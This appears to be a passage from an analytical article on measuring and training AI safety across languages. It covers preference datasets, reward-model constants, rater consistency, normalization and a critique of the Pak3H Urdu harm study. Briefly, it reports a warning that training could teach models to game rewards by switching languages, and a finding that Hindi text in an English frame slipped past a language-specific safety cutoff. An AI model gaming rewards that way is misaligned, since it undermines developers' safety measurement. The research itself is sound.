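|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the answers | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 3,603 people in five countries | GPT-4 |
| Type of judgment | Score from 1 to 100 | Best of four | Better of two |
| Languages | Almost all English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Six of the eight collected |
| Shared between populations | Models; prompts only by chance | Translated prompts | The judge |

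In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Prompts overlapped only by chance, as when seven religious and seven irreligious people asked roughly the same question, whether God exists.

The 21 models that produced the answers may not work as anchors, because it is doubtful that each model is equally good at whatever people in different places ask about. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia, but Kirk and colleagues warn that differences in topic can produce such shifts. They also find that rankings from samples of 100 people are noisy.

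The sliders record how good or bad a rater found each answer, which choices do not. Scores of 90 and 80 imply the same choice as scores of 30 and 20, but only the second pair suggests that both answers were bad. Unlike choices, however, scores also depend on how strict each rater is, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset built mainly by researchers at Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them not in English. Annotators judged answers to their own prompts and to some of 1,146 prepared ones, which professionals had translated from English. The paper describes translating the prompts but not the answers, which a Llama model generated, so annotators who saw the same prompt in different languages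 did not necessarily judge the same answers. Indian annotators worked in Hindi or English, and the judgments of those working in English could be linked to Americans' if both groups saw the same answers. Even then, we would learn little about harm from the prepared prompts, because the instructions for generating them excluded hate speech, politics, physical health and several other sensitive subjects.

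The same researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, using 60 prompts with four answers each. Professionals translated the prompts and answers, except for a few that didn't suit another culture. This nearly crossed design can show whether Brazilians choose a religious answer more often than the French do. Everyone saw versions of the same answers, so the survey has anchors but no separate local outputs to measure with them.

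For the Aya data in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had native speakers write about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. A language model rephrased some of these to produce more, two models answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. People wrote the original prompts, but the preferences are GPT-4's. Although GPT-4 judged every language, its choices don't show how answers in different languages compare, because it never compared an answer in Hindi with one in French.

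The researchers also used GPT-4 to measure how often models gave harmful answers, and checked its labels against human ratings in six languages. People rated 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 labeled 30.8% harmful. After safety training, the figures fell to 30.5% and 14.4%. Both measures show that training removed roughly half of the harmful answers, but the human figures are about twice as high as GPT-4's.

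Most newer datasets also consist of comparisons. *mR3* (2025), a project that trains multilingual reward models, draws on about 40,000 human comparisons in 13 languages and on Chatbot Arena votes in 126 languages. *MENLO* (2025) adds 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties and reports that LLM judges benefit significantly from comparing answers. This is a good reason to collect comparisons, but a dataset that contains only comparisons doesn't show how high or low each answer would be rated on its own.

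### Where the constant matters

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, each one unit more harmful in language B. A reward model trained on comparisons can't detect this difference. Suppose it happens to center the rewards for every prompt on zero:

| | Harm in A | Harm in B | Learned reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1 |

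If a developer generates all three answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward, the user gets answer 1 in both languages, which is correct.

Training on the reward also works in principle. Developers usually add a penalty, based on a quantity called KL divergence, for moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution is

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

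where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every numerator by exp(c / β), and multiplies Z by the same amount, so nothing changes. With β = 1 and three equally likely answers at the start, their probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9% in both languages. Aakanksha and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its formula contains only the difference between two answers, so the constant never appears.

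The constant does matter when someone treats a reward as an absolute level. Suppose the developer wants to block any answer with a harm above 2.5 and works out from language A that this means a reward below −0.5. The filter blocks answer 3 in both languages but lets through answer 2 in language B, even though that answer has a harm of 3.0. Anyone using the same cutoff to report results would count one third of the answers as too harmful in each language, but the correct share for language B is two thirds.

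A safety constraint fails in a similar way. Suppose the developer trains for helpfulness while keeping average harm below 2.2. If the three answers are equally common and the languages have equal weight, the true average is 2.5. The reward model, calibrated in language A, estimates it at 2.0, so the constraint appears to be met. Because one constraint covers both languages, the developer also loses a reason to make the model safer in language A.

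Even picking the best answer is safe only when the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. One model in the ten-language test answered most Telugu prompts in English. If a reward model generally scores Telugu text higher, that advantage doesn't cancel when a Telugu answer is compared with an English answer to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues warn that training could therefore teach models to earn rewards by switching languages.

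Their 23-language study of translated answers shows that reward scores can differ greatly in level between languages. The reward models were often more than 90% accurate at picking the better of two answers. Yet with one cutoff for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. One model scored an English answer that accepted the premise of "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" at −4.51, which failed, and the Ukrainian version at 3.57, which passed.

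Scores tended to be higher in languages whose text the underlying model assigned lower probability. This is consistent with the idea that comparisons don't fix the overall level of scores in each language, so that level can vary with something irrelevant. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LLM judges that rate answers directly from 1 to 5 show a similar bias.

### Less consistent raters weaken training

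Comparisons remove strictness, but they don't remove differences in how consistently people choose. Sun and colleagues represent this with a factor, here called q:

probability of choosing the better answer = σ(q × true difference in reward).

A rater with a q of 0 is guessing, and one with a very large q is always right. Suppose two answers differ in safety by 2 in both languages, but q is 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Group A picks the safer answer 88% of the time and group B 73%. A standard reward model does not include q, so it learns a difference of 2 in language A and 1 in language B.

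In language B, the safer answer still has the higher reward, but training favors it less strongly. With β = 0.5 and two answers that start out equally likely, the ideal solution gives the safer answer 98% of the time in language A and 88% in language B. The model is therefore less safe in language B because that language's raters were less consistent.

The comparisons alone determine only the product of q and the true difference. Group B's choices would look the same if its raters were as consistent as group A's and the answers really differed by only 1. A truly divided population would also produce a small difference, and whether to keep that difference is the question of norms that DICES and D3CODE raise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects as a standard assumption of Bradley-Terry reward models and says such assumptions often fail in practice.

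### What reward normalization does

Training programs often normalize rewards by subtracting the average of a batch and dividing by its standard deviation. One might hope that this would remove the unwanted constant. Suppose a batch contains the two answers in each language from the last example:

| | Safer and riskier answer in A | Safer and riskier answer in B | Difference in A | Difference in B |
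|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Normalized by batch | 1.26, −1.26 | 0.63, −0.63 | 2.53 | 1.26 |
| 4 added to B, then normalized by batch | −0.46, −1.39 | 1.16, 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Normalized by prompt | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2 | 2 |

Adding 4 to the rewards in language B should have no effect, but it increases the batch's standard deviation. Dividing by this larger number shrinks the reward differences within each language by almost two thirds, while the KL penalty stays the same. With β = 0.5, the ideal share of safer answers falls from 99% to 87% in language A and from 93% to 72% in language B.

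Subtracting the batch average causes less trouble. In the third row, both answers in language A are below average, so each update makes the sampled answer less likely. These effects cancel over many samples because the probabilities must add up to 1, but they make training noisier.

Normalizing rewards within each prompt, as group relative policy optimization does, removes both the constant and the difference in consistency, so training is equally strong in the two languages. However, it gives a choice between two nearly equivalent answers as much weight as a choice between a refusal and bomb instructions. The normalized rewards also can't be used to set a filter's threshold, because they average zero for every prompt. The method makes the groups equal by construction, as standardizing questionnaire answers within countries does.

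### Pak3H and the Urdu harm scores

A safety classifier gives each text a level without comparisons. But that level can also shift with the language, and such a shift is easily mistaken for a change in the model being tested. In *Pak3H*, Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) produced Urdu versions of 12,584 English question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Annotators first adapted about 16% of the pairs to Pakistan, for example by changing Girl Scouts to Girl Guides, and left the content of the rest unchanged. A translation model then translated the pairs, and people corrected the results.

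A classifier trained mainly on English estimated the probability of 14 kinds of harm in each pair. It flagged a pair as unsafe if the highest of these probabilities passed a threshold.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Average of the highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74.1% | 68.0% |
| Urdu, adapted and corrected | 88.7% | 62.0% |
| Urdu, machine translation only | 93.1% | Not reported |

The classifier flagged more of the Urdu texts than the English ones but gave them lower probabilities on average, which can happen if its Urdu scores cluster in the middle. Suppose seven of ten English texts score 95% and three score 5%, while nine of ten Urdu texts score 66% and one scores 26%. The averages are 68% and 62%, as in the real data. The classifier flags seven English texts and nine Urdu ones at a threshold of 50%, but the same seven English texts and no Urdu ones at 80%.

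Hashmat and colleagues first describe the lower probabilities as a possible calibration difference, but then conclude that the safety gap comes from "genuine model behavior rather than classifier limitations". The data can't support this conclusion, because no language model answered the questions in Urdu. The classifier scored existing English answers and their translations, so the higher rate doesn't show that any model's safeguards work worse in Urdu.

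Cultural adaptation can't explain much of the increase either. If the adapted pairs were flagged at the average rate in English, about a quarter of them were originally considered safe. Even if all of these became unsafe, the overall rate would rise by only about 4 points, and the actual increase was 14.6. Most of the increase must therefore come from pairs whose content stayed the same. The machine translations were also flagged at a higher rate than the adapted and corrected versions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if adaptation had exposed harms that English tests miss.

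The researchers' main defense is a check of 300 Urdu texts and their English counterparts, in which the classifier agreed with people on 88% of the Urdu texts and 92% of the English ones. These figures don't show the direction of the errors. If all the Urdu disagreements were false alarms and most of the English ones were missed harms, the errors would raise the Urdu rate by 12 points and lower the English rate by several points, which could account for the whole gap.

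The dataset is more useful for calibrating the classifier than for testing a model's behavior. Its directly translated pairs contain the same output in both languages, so if the translations preserve the harm, the increase in flags on the Urdu versions estimates how much the classifier's behavior changes in Urdu. To test a model's behavior, researchers could have the model answer the questions in both languages and ask bilingual people to label the answers.

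### Ways to recover the missing level

The most direct remedy is to have bilingual raters judge which of two answers is more harmful, one in language A and one in language B. If the rewards within each language are already known and the pairs are closely matched, the standard error of the difference in level between the languages is about 2 / √n, or 0.10 for 400 independent comparisons. The raters' general strictness cancels out, but if they are stricter in one language than in the other, that difference directly biases the estimate, as it does with any bilingual link.

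One constant per language may not be enough, because rewards for different prompts in the same language can also have different constants. Raters who speak only one language can help by comparing answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. They also show that, under certain assumptions, answers to different prompts tend to differ more, so annotators choose correctly more often. But deciding whether bad medical advice is worse than a religious insult may be harder than their model assumes.

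Existing projects could add such comparisons fairly cheaply. All the Community Alignment annotators knew some English, because the instructions were in English, so some of those in France or Brazil could also compare English answers with answers in their own language. These annotators' views might differ from those of people who know no English.

Another option is to ask raters whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better. This distinguishes a choice between two good answers from a choice between two terrible ones. But the acceptability label depends on the rater's threshold, a problem that comparisons avoid. Accept-or-reject labels are therefore enough for a filter that follows local standards, but not for comparing harm rates across languages.

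Comparisons can also use shared anchor outputs, which removes the need for bilingual raters. Each group compares its local answers with a translation of the same anchor answer. Suppose group A judges a typical local answer safer than the anchor 73% of the time, and group B does so 50% of the time. The answer in language A is then 1 unit safer than the anchor and the one in language B is as safe as the anchor, so the harm gap is 1 unit. This assumes that the anchor is equally harmful in both languages and that the groups are equally consistent. A second anchor would make it possible to correct for differences in consistency, just as two vignettes can correct both a shift and a stretch.

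Zhou and colleagues used translations as anchors for the reward models themselves. Subtracting a separate offset for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. The gap did not close completely, partly because the spread of scores also differed between languages. Separate cutoffs also require the system to identify the language correctly. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labeled 44% of the texts as English, and applying the English cutoff to those texts raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

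*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same idea during training. Its reward measures how similar an answer is to a reference text, but similarity scores vary between language pairs even when the meaning is the same. The method estimates this variation from 30 translated pairs per language pair and adjusts the rewards. A language model produces the translations, so its consistent errors in any one language will affect the correction.

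Corrections without an anchor are riskier. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) presents a method that needs no human labels and brought rankings in seven languages into complete agreement. The paper acknowledges that the method provides no way to tell, for an individual language, whether it is removing a bias or a genuine difference.

A developer can train one reward model with a separate output, or head, for each population. This preserves differences in preferences, but comparisons leave an unknown constant added to all of each head's rewards. For example, head A might give answers 1 and 2 rewards of 1 and 0, while head B gives them 0 and 1. A developer who wants to protect the less satisfied group might choose the answer whose lower reward is highest, but here the answers tie. Adding 3 to both of head B's rewards would make answer 1 win, and subtracting 3 would make answer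 2 win, though head B would fit the comparisons equally well in either case.

Averaging the heads avoids the problem of each head's unknown constant, because the constant adds the same amount to both answers. But the population with more consistent raters will have larger differences in reward and therefore more influence on the average. Separate heads are most useful when each one serves only its own population. To combine them fairly, the developer still needs anchors or bilingual comparisons to put them on a common scale.
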